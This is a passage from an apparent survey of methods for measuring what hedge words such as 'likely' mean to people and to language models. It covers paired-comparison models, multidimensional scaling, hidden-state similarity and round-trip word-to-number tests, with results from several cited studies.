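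$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{d}\right),\qquad d^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. The probability is .5 when the means are the same and approaches 1 as *μ*ᵢ pulls ahead.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each phrase a single score *s*:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

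The odds of choosing *i* over *j* depend only on the difference between their scores, so odds multiply along a chain of phrases. If someone chooses "likely" over "possible" 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and "almost certain" over "likely" 90% of the time (9 to 1), the model predicts that they will choose "almost certain" over "possible" about 97% of the time (36 to 1). If they actually did so 70% of the time, the three phrases would not fit on one scale.

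Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk regard the differences between Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model as minor. For hedge words, though, Thurstone's model has the advantage that each phrase can have its own *σ*, while the Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for an unusually vague phrase.

Neither model gives a probability for any phrase. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score changes none of the predictions. The scores may show that "likely" lies midway between "possible" and "almost certain", but not that it means 70%.

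### Placing words among percentages

The remedy is to include phrases such as "a 70% chance" among the items. A subject compares "likely" with "a 50% chance", "a 55% chance" and so on, and the researcher plots how often "likely" wins. If the percentages have no vagueness of their own, Thurstone's formula becomes

$$P(\text{word}\succ x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-x}{s}\right)$$

Here *m* is the percentage at which the subject chooses each phrase half the time, and it gives the word's location on the probability scale. The number *s* measures the word's spread by how gradually the curve falls.

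Suppose "likely" wins 84% of its comparisons with a 60% chance, 50% of those with a 70% chance and 16% of those with an 80% chance. Then *m* is 70 and *s* is 10. The win rates also show the shape of the spread. In Thurstone's account, the difference between two win rates is the share of the word's values that fall between those two chances, so 34% of the values (84% minus 50%) fall between 60 and 70. The researcher can compare these shares with the reported distribution, even though the subject named no numbers in the comparisons.

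A curve may be shallow because the word is vague, because the subject switches between two meanings, or because the subject isn't paying attention. Asking whether "possible" is more or less probable than 30% also makes little sense to someone who takes the word to cover everything above zero.

In *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) mixed words and percentages in this way and timed the answers. In their first experiment, 20 people compared the 91 possible pairs of seven words, from "impossible" to "certain", and seven percentages, from 5% to 95%. They chose the higher probability in one session and the lower in the other.

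People took about 1.1 seconds to choose between two percentages and about 1.6 seconds when at least one item was a word. When they saw the same pair again with the sides swapped, they changed their choice for 1.7% of pairs of percentages, 9.3% of pairs of words and 12.4% of mixed pairs.

In other respects, people treated words like numbers. They chose faster when the two items were further apart, and they found the higher of two high items faster than the lower. Both effects are well known from comparisons of digits and of the sizes of objects. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues take them as evidence that words and percentages draw on the same inner sense of probability. The order of the words also stayed largely the same when percentages were mixed in. It didn't change for 9 of the 20 people, and most of the others' rankings differed by a single swap.

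After the timed choices, people went through the pairs again with no time limit and marked how many times more certain one item was than the other. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues used these ratios to place all 14 items on a line from 0 ("impossible") to 1 ("certain"). "Likely" landed at .60 and "probable" at .61, between 65% (at .56) and 80% (at .80). Judged against those two percentages, both words stand for just under 70%, which agrees well with the surveys. The percentages are needed as reference points because reading .60 directly as a probability would have given 60%.

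"Possible" came out at .49, next to 50% at .48. That is well above the 37% to 42% found in surveys of people and close to the average of 51 that Petridis and colleagues obtained when they asked models for numbers. Individual rankings of the 14 items again varied widely around the average, with "possible" in eleven different positions.

A second experiment, with 12 new people, tested whether vagueness explains the slower answers. It used membership functions from direct ratings and calculated how far two phrases overlap:

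$$O_{xy}=\max_p\ \min\{\mu_x(p),\,\mu_y(p)\}$$

For a word and an exact percentage, the overlap is the word's membership value at that percentage. If "likely" has a value of .4 at 55%, its overlap with "a 55% chance" is .4. For a typical participant, overlap alone accounted for 37% of the variation in response times, compared with 27% for a measure of distance. A model that combined the two and allowed extra time for any pair containing a word accounted for 46%. The direct ratings therefore predicted response times in a task that involved no rating, which is good evidence that they measure something real.

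Response times don't indicate how hard a comparison is for a language model, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. The length of the model's reasoning before it answers might, but no study appears to have tried this on hedge words. A choice probability close to .5 is a simpler sign of a hard comparison.

### Choices by language models

In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, an early study, Sileo and Moens had language models choose between hedge words. They used pairs of sentences for which people had judged how probable the second sentence was, given the first. In one pair, the first sentence says that a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, and the second, that a man takes a picture, has a probability of 1. Sileo and Moens made two versions of each second sentence, one with a suitable hedge word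 ("It is certain that a man takes a picture") and one with a hedge word at least 40 percentage points off ("It is unlikely that ..."). A model passed if it gave the suitable version the higher score.

GPT-2 was right 45.6% of the time and RoBERTa 53.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Two researchers who did the task themselves averaged 89.5%. After training on examples of the task, RoBERTa reached 84.4%, so it could learn to match words to probabilities but had not learned to do so from ordinary text. Both models had fewer than 130 million parameters, so their failure is weak evidence about today's much larger models. The test also requires a model to judge how probable the event is, so a wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstood the word.

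*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only study in which recent models systematically compared hedge words with one another. It used models because radiologists interpret such words inconsistently when they rate them directly. The study covered 42 common phrases from chest X-ray reports, including "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded". Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and the medical model MedGemma saw pairs of sentences from the reports, with the name of the disease or other finding hidden, and chose the sentence that came closer to saying the finding was certainly present. Each model compared all 861 pairs of phrases ten times, with different sentences, making 8,610 choices.

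Rabaey and colleagues fed the choices into TrueSkill, a system for rating computer game players that treats each comparison as a match. Like Thurstone's model, it assumes that performance varies around an average. "Most likely" ranked highest and "less likely" lowest. Using only five comparisons per pair gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of .996. Any two models made the same choice about 86% of the time. Six doctors judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the models' combined ranking on 78% of them on average. Agreement ranged from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for an internist.

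The ranking looks sound, but the probabilities attached to it didn't come from the models. Two radiologists judged example sentences for the top and bottom phrases, which gave averages of .839 and .170. Rabaey and colleagues then drew an S-shaped curve through these two points:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089\,(\mu-24.89)}}$$

A phrase with a rating midway between the two ends gets a probability of about .5, whatever number the models attach to it. If the list of phrases had included percentages, the models' own choices would have determined each phrase's probability. The ratings also don't measure vagueness. TrueSkill gives an uncertainty for each phrase, but this is uncertainty about the phrase's average rating, and it shrinks as comparisons are added. The published procedure doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, so any tendency to choose the first sentence could have affected some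 of the results.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used model comparisons of whole texts in *From 'May' to 'Is'* to test whether models change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. They had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewritten version, because older tools that scored one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score. On 240 pairs, the model's choices had a rank correlation of .47 with the average human judgment, compared with .34 for a typical individual. Using this measure, they found that most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as to make it sound less certain.

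In a study of single words, the prompt would need to ask which phrase indicates a higher probability rather than which expresses more certainty. "Almost certainly not" expresses more certainty than "possible" but indicates a lower probability.

People usually judge more accurately when they compare than when they rate, but this may not hold for language models. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested both methods on political texts, for example by measuring how negative a campaign advertisement was. Comparisons beat plain ratings from 1 to 9, which bunched on a few numbers. But when Licht and colleagues replaced each rating with an average weighted by the model's token probabilities, direct rating usually ranked the texts as well or better. These are the results for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, which saw five worked examples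 in each prompt:

| | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | .84 | .87 | .16 | .20 |
| Negative advertising | .87 | .92 | .19 | .17 |
| Political grandstanding | .56 | .66 | .19 | .29 |

The error measures how far the scores are from reference scores based on human comparisons. The models' comparisons did better on this measure for two of the three topics. That matters for hedge words because a researcher wants the distances between them as well as their order. But Licht and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate both the reference scores and the scores from the models' comparisons, which may have given the models' comparisons an advantage on this measure.

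### Running the comparisons on a model

No study appears to have placed hedge words among percentages by having a language model choose between the two, but the experiment would be fairly small. Pairing each of 11 words with each of 19 percentages from 5% to 95%, in both orders, would take 418 questions. Petridis and colleagues collected 2,090 answers for each version of their prompt.

To learn how often a person chooses "likely" over "a 65% chance", a researcher has to ask the same question many times. With a language model, the researcher can label the two phrases A and B and get that figure from the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters, if the provider discloses token probabilities.

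The order of the options matters because many models favour one position. The researcher can add a term for this to the Bradley–Terry model, as *DIAL* (2026) describes for models that judge texts. For a word and a percentage *x*, with *P* as the probability of choosing the word, this gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{m-x}{k}\pm b$$

where *k* describes how gradually the curve falls and *b* is the preference for the first position. The sign is plus when the word comes first and minus when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes *b*. The table shows an invented model with *m* = 70, *k* = 4 and *b* = 1:

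| "Likely" against | Chooses "likely" when it is first | Chooses "likely" when it is second | After averaging the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | .97 | .82 | .92 |
| 65% | .90 | .56 | .78 |
| 70% | .73 | .27 | .50 |
| 75% | .44 | .10 | .22 |
| 80% | .18 | .03 | .08 |

A researcher who always put "likely" first would conclude that it means 74%, and one who always put it second would conclude that it means 66%. The correction assumes that the preference for one position is equally strong in every pair. *DIAL* cites evidence that its strength varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so the researcher should check this assumption. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also recorded which position each model favoured.

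The choices should also be free of circles, in which a model puts "probable" above "likely", "likely" above "a 70% chance", and "a 70% chance" above "probable". If *wᵢ* is the number of other items that item *i* beats, the number of circular triples among *n* items is

$$\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{w_i}{2}$$

because every triple without a circle has exactly one item that beats the other two. Eleven words form 165 triples, of which about 41 would be circular if the model chose at random. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a further method that splits the choices into a part that fits a single ranking and parts that don't.

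*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that combining judgments from both orders of a pair reduced circular judgments by 17% to 44% for stronger models, but could increase them for weaker models that relied heavily on position. Letting a model declare a tie worsened both position bias and circularity. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also advise against allowing ties in human experiments, because ties complicate the analysis.

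Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a model judging texts made more circular choices when it reasoned first, even though its accuracy improved. With hedge words, a model that reasons first may also write that "likely" usually means about 70% and then compare 70 with the percentage in the question. The task would then amount to direct scaling and couldn't serve as an independent check. Rabaey and colleagues didn't allow Gemini to reason, though their aim was to compare the four models on equal terms.

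A harder problem is that many models are nearly deterministic. A model might choose "likely" over "a 68% chance" with a probability of .999 and over "a 69% chance" with a probability of .001. The plot then shows a step instead of a curve. A researcher can locate the step to within one point in seven questions by halving a 100-point interval each time, but the step gives almost no information about spread. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that comparisons can't reliably show how far apart two items are if everyone gives the same answer.

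Some models may not behave this way. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested other kinds of magnitude and found that a Llama model's sensitivity to differences was within the human range, but a Mistral model's was not.

Raising the temperature makes the curve smoother but doesn't solve the problem. With two options, a temperature of *T* divides the log-odds by *T*, so *k* becomes *kT*. The curve's standard deviation is *kπ*/√3, which for the invented model is 7.3 points at a temperature of 1, 3.6 at 0.5 and 14.5 at 2. The researcher could therefore get almost any spread by choosing a temperature. The point of equal choice, *m*, is a more dependable measurement than *k* because it stays at 70 at every temperature. The average of a model's stated numbers, by contrast, can move with temperature.

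The researcher could instead find the step in many different sentences and measure how much it moves. This would show how much the word's location depends on the sentence, which is useful to know but is not the same as vagueness.

The task with one word and two probabilities works better, as long as the answers are graded. Even if a model gives the same reply every time a question is repeated, its answers can show that "likely" describes 70% much better than 50% but only slightly better than 80%, which is enough to construct a membership function. Belem, Wu and colleagues used five verbal options, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", which could replace the arrow in the 1987 experiment. The answers would again be magnitudes, but only in five coarse steps, and the researcher could check them against the ordering conditions. With six probabilities and both orders, this takes 30 questions per word.

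## Mapping hedge words by how similar they seem

Multidimensional scaling starts by asking subjects how different two phrases are. The subjects decide what counts as a difference, whereas asking which phrase is more probable forces every phrase onto one scale. The method then places similar phrases close together on a map, and the researcher looks for a pattern. If hedge words differ only in probability, they should all fit on a line.

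### From dissimilarities to a map

Suppose someone rates how different five hedge words are, from 0 (no difference) to 100 (completely different), and gives these invented answers:

| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 22 | | | |
| Likely | 50 | 28 | | |
| Almost certain | 64 | 42 | 14 | |
| Apparently | 40 | 26 | 30 | 40 |

The first four words fit exactly on a line. With "unlikely" at 0, "possible" at 22, "likely" at 50 and "almost certain" at 64, every distance matches its rating. "Apparently" doesn't fit anywhere on this line. "Possible" and "likely" are 28 apart, so a point's distances to them add up to 28 if it lies between them and differ by 28 if it doesn't. The ratings of "apparently" against these two words are 26 and 30, which add up to 56 and differ by 4.

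Adding a second dimension solves the problem. If "apparently" is placed level with 32 on the line but 24 units to one side, all four of its distances are correct. For example, its distance from "unlikely" is √(32² + 24²) = 40.

Real ratings never fit perfectly, so researchers measure the misfit, which they call stress:

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-\hat\delta_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

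Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between words *i* and *j* on the map, and *δ̂*ᵢⱼ is their rated dissimilarity. A computer program starts from rough positions and moves the words until the stress stops falling. The best arrangement of all five words on a line has a stress of .17. It puts "apparently" between "possible" and "likely", only 14 units from "possible" and about 20 from "likely". In two dimensions the stress is zero.

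The hat on *δ* shows that the program can replace the ratings with any numbers in the same order that fit the map better. Many studies use only the order of the ratings, because a rating of 40 may not mean twice as much difference as a rating of 20. Replacing the ratings makes low stress easier to achieve.

Adding a dimension also makes it easier to get low stress, so researchers can't simply choose the map with the lowest stress. They usually stop adding dimensions when the stress no longer falls much or when they can't interpret the result. The number of words also limits how many dimensions they can use. Twelve words form only 66 pairs, and a three-dimensional map of them has 30 adjustable coordinates, not counting the map's location and orientation.

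The axes have no meaning until someone interprets them, because rotating or flipping the map leaves every distance the same. The ratings therefore don't show which direction represents probability. One way to identify it is to find the direction along which the words' positions best match the numbers from a survey. Even then, the map's units aren't probabilities. In the example, "likely" is at 50 only because "unlikely" is at 0.

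### What a single number hides

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment in which people advised a migraine patient on whether to try a controversial treatment. When people read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all of them advised her to try it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did. The researchers took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of the people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

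The two phrases differ in direction. "Some possibility" draws attention to the chance that the treatment will work, and "quite uncertain" to the chance that it won't. A phrase's direction shows in the reasons people give after it. Someone might say "it is possible that she will win the race, because she is in excellent shape", but "it is not certain that she will win, because she was injured recently". Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, report that 43 Norwegian students took their language's word for "possible" to mean 52.6% on average and the phrase for "not certain" to mean 48.1%. In a survey that asks only for numbers, these phrases would look nearly synonymous despite their opposite directions.

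Some low-probability phrases, such as "a slight possibility", point towards the event, while others, such as "doubtful", point away from it. "A small probability" is ambiguous, because "probability" suggests reasons why the event might happen and "small" suggests reasons why it might not.

Hedge words can also indicate how the speaker came to believe something, which neither a probability nor a direction captures. A doctor who says "this is reportedly an allergic reaction" is passing on what someone else said, while "obviously" suggests that anyone with the same information would agree.

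### Twelve adverbs in doctors' opinions

Segalowitz, Doucerain and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication*, appear to have been the first to apply multidimensional scaling to hedge words. Their participants were 69 students in Australia and 19 in Canada, all native or dominant English speakers. The students read pairs of opinions from two doctors that differed in one adverb, such as "This possibly means you pulled a muscle" and "This presumably means you pulled a muscle", and rated the difference on a nine-point scale. The 12 adverbs studied form 66 pairs, four of which went unrated because of a mistake in the materials.

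To limit the influence of careless answers, Segalowitz and colleagues gave more weight to people whose ratings agreed with the rest of their group, and left out eight Australians and three Canadians who agreed too little. They then made two- and three-dimensional maps. Stress measures how poorly a map fits the ratings. Below .05 is usually considered excellent, .05 to .10 good, .10 to .20 fair and anything higher poor. Adding the third dimension lowered stress from .112 to .075 for the Australians and from .088 to .046 for the Canadians.

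Both groups' maps have three dimensions, but the case for the third is weak for the Australians. Adding it raised the share of variation explained from 86.2% to only 86.7%, compared with a rise from 89.2% to 94.1% for the Canadians.

The first dimension ran from confident adverbs, such as "definitely", to less confident ones, such as "possibly". The adverbs fell in a very similar order along it in the two countries, with a rank correlation of .91. Segalowitz and colleagues didn't name the other two dimensions. They used a separate procedure to sort the adverbs into four clusters by their positions on the map. One cluster in each country consisted mostly of words for second-hand or indirect knowledge, such as "supposedly".

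"Evidently" fitted worst in both countries, accounting for about a quarter of the total stress. Linguists also disagree about whether the word conveys confidence, because the speaker has evidence, or doubt, because the speaker is only drawing a conclusion.

Nissen and Meuter (2023), in *The impact of bilinguality and language context*, used the same task to compare native English speakers with people who learned English as a second language. They tested Australians who spoke only English and two groups of native Russian speakers, one living in Australia and the other almost all living in Russia. The table shows the clusters from both studies and the number of people whose ratings went into each map.

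| Speakers | People | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Australians, 2016 study | 61 | certainly, clearly, definitely / evidently, likely, obviously / possibly, probably / apparently, presumably, reportedly, supposedly |
| Canadians, 2016 study | 16 | certainly, clearly, definitely, obviously / evidently, likely, probably / apparently, possibly, presumably, supposedly / reportedly |
| Australians, 2023 study | 57 | certainly, clearly, definitely, evidently, obviously / likely, possibly / probably / apparently, presumably, reportedly, supposedly |
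| Russian speakers in Australia | 20 | certainly, clearly, definitely, obviously / evidently, probably, reportedly / likely, possibly / apparently, presumably, supposedly |
| Russian speakers in Russia | 16 | clearly, definitely, evidently, obviously, reportedly / certainly, likely, possibly / presumably, probably, supposedly / apparently |

The Australians' groupings were closer to those of Russian speakers in Australia than to those of Russian speakers in Russia. Nissen and Meuter attribute this to the greater exposure to English of the Russian speakers in Australia, and suggest that "evidently" changed clusters partly because Russian has no exact equivalent. But "evidently" also changed clusters between the two samples of Australians, so a new sample can change the clusters without any difference in native language. The Russian speakers were also about 15 to 20 years older than the Australians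 on average.

The maps for the Russian speakers are less trustworthy than their low stress suggests. They explained only 55% of the variation in the ratings for the group in Australia and 52% for the group in Russia, even though their stress values of .010 and .028 look excellent. A program that uses only the order of the ratings can sometimes reach very low stress by bunching the words into a few tight clumps, which may have happened here.

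"Likely" and "probably" fell into the same cluster only among the Canadians, although the probabilities people give for "likely" and "probable" in surveys differ by only about one percentage point. People may hear a difference between the two adverbs that has nothing to do with probability. The design could also explain the result, since each pair of adverbs appeared in only one sentence and the clustering procedure always produced four groups. The split between confident adverbs and the rest is more dependable than the finer groupings. Neither study can show whether direction is a separate dimension, because the list had no clearly negative phrases such as "doubtful" or "not certain".

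### Maps from a model's judgements

A researcher can give the same rating task to a language model. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed early on that this can work, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received only text, such as a code for each colour. Each prompt included three examples with human ratings, and they averaged ten answers per pair.

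| Stimuli | Highest correlation with human data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | .92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | .89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | .89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | .57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | .54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the sound of different instruments) | .42 | GPT-3.5 |

The .57 correlation for consonants is relatively high, since the average ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at only .46. Multidimensional scaling of the models' answers recovered well-known patterns, including the colour wheel for GPT-4 and, for GPT-3, a spiral of tones in which notes an octave apart lay close together. The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them. But the models could have used textbook knowledge, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when asked to explain its ratings. A similar map of hedge words might reflect what a model has read about the words rather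 than how it uses them.

No study appears to have mapped hedge words this way. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) is the closest work on their different kinds of meaning. It starts from a linguistic theory that separates evidence (the source of a speaker's information) from commitment (how strongly the speaker supports the claim). These could be two dimensions of a map, but the experiments tested whether eight open models chose suitable words rather than how similar the words are.

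In one experiment, models read stories about a toy in one of three boxes and chose between "has to" and "may" to describe where it was. "Has to" was correct if the story ruled out two boxes, and "may" if it ruled out only one. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, and the four with 70 or 72 billion 80% to 95%. Qwen2-7B was right 51.2% of the time but got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of cases, so it almost always chose the same word for both. In the other experiment, the models chose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". The larger models scored only 61% to 73%, and all the model families did better with statements of fact than with statements about what someone believed.

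Li and colleagues' results give a reason to check that a model can use the words before interpreting its map. They can't show whether a model that chooses the words well treats evidence and commitment as separate dimensions. A researcher could test this by giving a model the 66 pairs of doctors' opinions in both orders, 132 questions in all, and comparing the results with the human maps. Adding "doubtful" and "not certain" would bring in direction and raise the number of questions to 182. Models' tendency to give round numbers would probably produce many tied ratings, so averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, would be better than using a single reply.

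### Maps from hidden states

The second source of dissimilarities is the model's hidden states, which need no rating question. The researcher puts each hedge word into the same sentence, such as "It is ___ that she will win", and records the hidden state at the full stop. Using the full stop avoids comparing "likely" with a phrase made of several tokens, such as "almost certain". If **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the hidden states for two words, a common measure of their dissimilarity is

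$$\delta_{ij}=1-\frac{\mathbf h_i\cdot\mathbf h_j}{\lVert\mathbf h_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf h_j\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging over many sentences reduces the influence of any one of them.

This measure gives every number in the hidden state equal weight, although many of them may be unrelated to the property of interest. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) took the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, for written descriptions of pictures and used them to predict how similar people found pairs of those pictures. The plain cosine explained 23% of the variation in people's judgements. Giving each number its own weight raised this to 69% for the pictures used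 to set the weights and 46% for new pictures.

Weights of this kind would be risky with hedge words. BERT has 768 numbers in each hidden state, and twelve words provide only 66 dissimilarities, so the weights could fit almost any pattern. Weights fitted to human ratings would also make the model's map look more human. A researcher should at least test them on words left out of the fitting. *U-Space* (2026) instead defines directions inside models from words sorted in advance into uncertain ones, such as "doubtful", and certain ones, such as "unequivocally". These directions can be useful for measurement, but they can't reveal a dimension that the researcher didn't think of.

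### Similar spelling or similar meaning?

"Likely" and "unlikely" have nearly opposite meanings but differ by only two letters, so a model might rate them as similar because of their spelling. Something like this happens with numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how similar pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 were. They compared the ratings with the numerical difference, measured on a roughly logarithmic scale, and with the edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other (1 for 100 and 200).

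On average, numerical difference alone explained 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the items as integers reduced the share for edit distance to 16%, and telling them to treat the items as strings of characters raised it to 31%. The same mixture of numerical and string similarity appeared in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B.

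Similarity between digits also affected decisions. In one test, a model had to choose whether a chemical concentration of 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to the required 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the number with the more similar digits 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found a related problem in 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The two models they examined most closely treated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

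The same method can serve as a control for hedge words. If *m*ᵢ is the number the model gives for word *i*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the edit distance between two words divided by the length of the longer one, the researcher fits

$$\delta_{ij}=a+b\,|m_i-m_j|+c\,E_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

A value of *c* well above zero would suggest that spelling affects the dissimilarities. For phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", the formula needs another term for shared words. The list should also include pairs that are close in spelling but far apart in probability, and pairs for which the reverse is true. The edit distance from "likely" is 2 for "unlikely" and 7 for "probable", so a model that relies on spelling would rate "likely" as more similar to "unlikely" than to "probable".

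A model might place "likely" close to "unlikely" because the words are spelled alike, or because both concern probability and fit into the same sentences. Comparing "likely" with "doubtful" helps separate these explanations, since "doubtful" also means the event probably won't happen but is spelled nothing like "likely". If the model places "doubtful" close to "likely" as well, the shared subject is the more likely explanation; otherwise, spelling is.

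### Comparing two maps

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to skip the maps and calculate the rank correlation between their two lists of dissimilarities. There is then no need to decide how to rotate the maps, and the method works even if people used a nine-point scale and the model's dissimilarities came from cosines.

Procrustes alignment compares the maps themselves. The researcher centres both maps on the same point and scales each so that the squared distances of its words from that point add up to 1. The researcher then turns one map, flips it if necessary and adjusts its size until its words lie as close as possible to the same words on the other map. If **x**ᵢ and **y**ᵢ are the positions of word *i* on the two maps, the remaining mismatch is

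$$m^2=\min_{s,\,R}\ \sum_i\lVert\mathbf x_i-s\,R\,\mathbf y_i\rVert^2$$

where *R* is the rotation or flip and *s* the change in size. A mismatch of 0 means that the maps have the same shape, and 1 is the worst possible value.

Suppose the five-word map from the beginning represents people's judgments, and a model's map matches it for the first four words but puts "apparently" on the line at 32, as if it differed from the others only in probability. The rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities is still .91, which suggests close agreement. The Procrustes mismatch is .16, and about four-fifths of it comes from "apparently", so the alignment shows which word differs between the maps.

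Maps of a few words can match quite well by chance. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the words' names on one map many times and count how often the shuffled map matches the other as well as the original did. The same test works for the rank correlation, where ordinary significance tests are unsuitable because every word appears in several pairs. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence with five words, which have only 120 possible orders, compared with about 479 million for twelve.

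## The confidence behind the words a model chooses

The methods described so far measure how a model interprets hedge words that someone else has chosen. When a model answers a question, it chooses the words, and its usage may not match its interpretations. For example, a model could give 75% as the meaning of "likely" but use the word mostly for answers to which it assigns a 95% probability, or add it to any sentence that would otherwise sound blunt. To check for this, a researcher has to collect the hedge words a model uses and separately measure its confidence in the statements they qualify.

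### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues ran a round-trip test on 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase stood for. If a model turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error is 5. They repeated the test five times per model for each of 30 random numbers, 26 of them distinct.

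Some error is unavoidable. A model that only ever answers 25, 50, 75 or 95 can't return 43 exactly, however consistently it uses its words. A model with *k* different answers does best if it spaces them evenly. Each answer then lies in the middle of an interval of width *w* = 100/*k*, and the average distance from a random point in the interval to the middle is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}|x|\,dx=\frac{w}{4}=\frac{25}{k}$$

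With *k* = 1, this gives 25, the expected error of a model that always answers 50. The table shows nine of the 19 models.

| Model | Different numbers returned (*k*) | Lowest possible error (25/*k*) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
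| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

Fifteen models had an error below 25, and the best nine came within about 2 to 5 points of their lowest possible error. This minimum is only a rough guide, because erratic answers raise *k*, which lowers the minimum. GPT-OSS-20B returned 23 different numbers, more than GPT-5.5, but had an error of 8.27.

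The four models with errors above 25 may be no worse than a constant answer of 50. With only 30 random numbers, a constant answer's error has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so that error could easily have been 27 too. Petridis and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and checked how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. By this test, the answers of Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano clearly depended on the original numbers. The result was borderline for Llama3-8B, and Mistral-7B's result could have been due to chance (*p* = .10).

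A model can pass the shuffling test with an error above 25 if its answers are often close but sometimes far off, for instance because it reverses the scale. GPT-5.4 nano may have done this. Petridis and colleagues trace its errors to the step where it converts words to numbers. The prompt for that step lacked a reminder, included in their main experiment, that a higher number always means more likely.

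A low error doesn't show that a model uses words as people do. A model that turned 30 into "likely" and "likely" back into 30 would have a perfect score. The test also leaves out the most important part of ordinary use, because the researcher supplies the number and the model only has to choose a word for it. To answer a real question about history, a model has to form some degree of confidence and let it influence the choice of words. A model could do well on the round trip without doing either.

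Even when the researcher supplies the numbers, the subject of a forecast can affect which phrase a model chooses. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 probabilities drawn from an invented forecast about floods, cancer, gambling or another subject. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same central probability, whatever the subject. Its phrases were off by 8 points on average, measured from the midpoints of ranges set by experts. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points, and their choices changed with the subject, though in no consistent direction. Stating the central probability in the prompt didn't improve their choices, so they seem to have difficulty choosing the phrase rather than summarising the numbers.

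### Estimating the confidence behind each word

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied the hedge words that models chose while answering questions. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that ranged from school science to obscure facts. They told the models to hedge their answers precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence.

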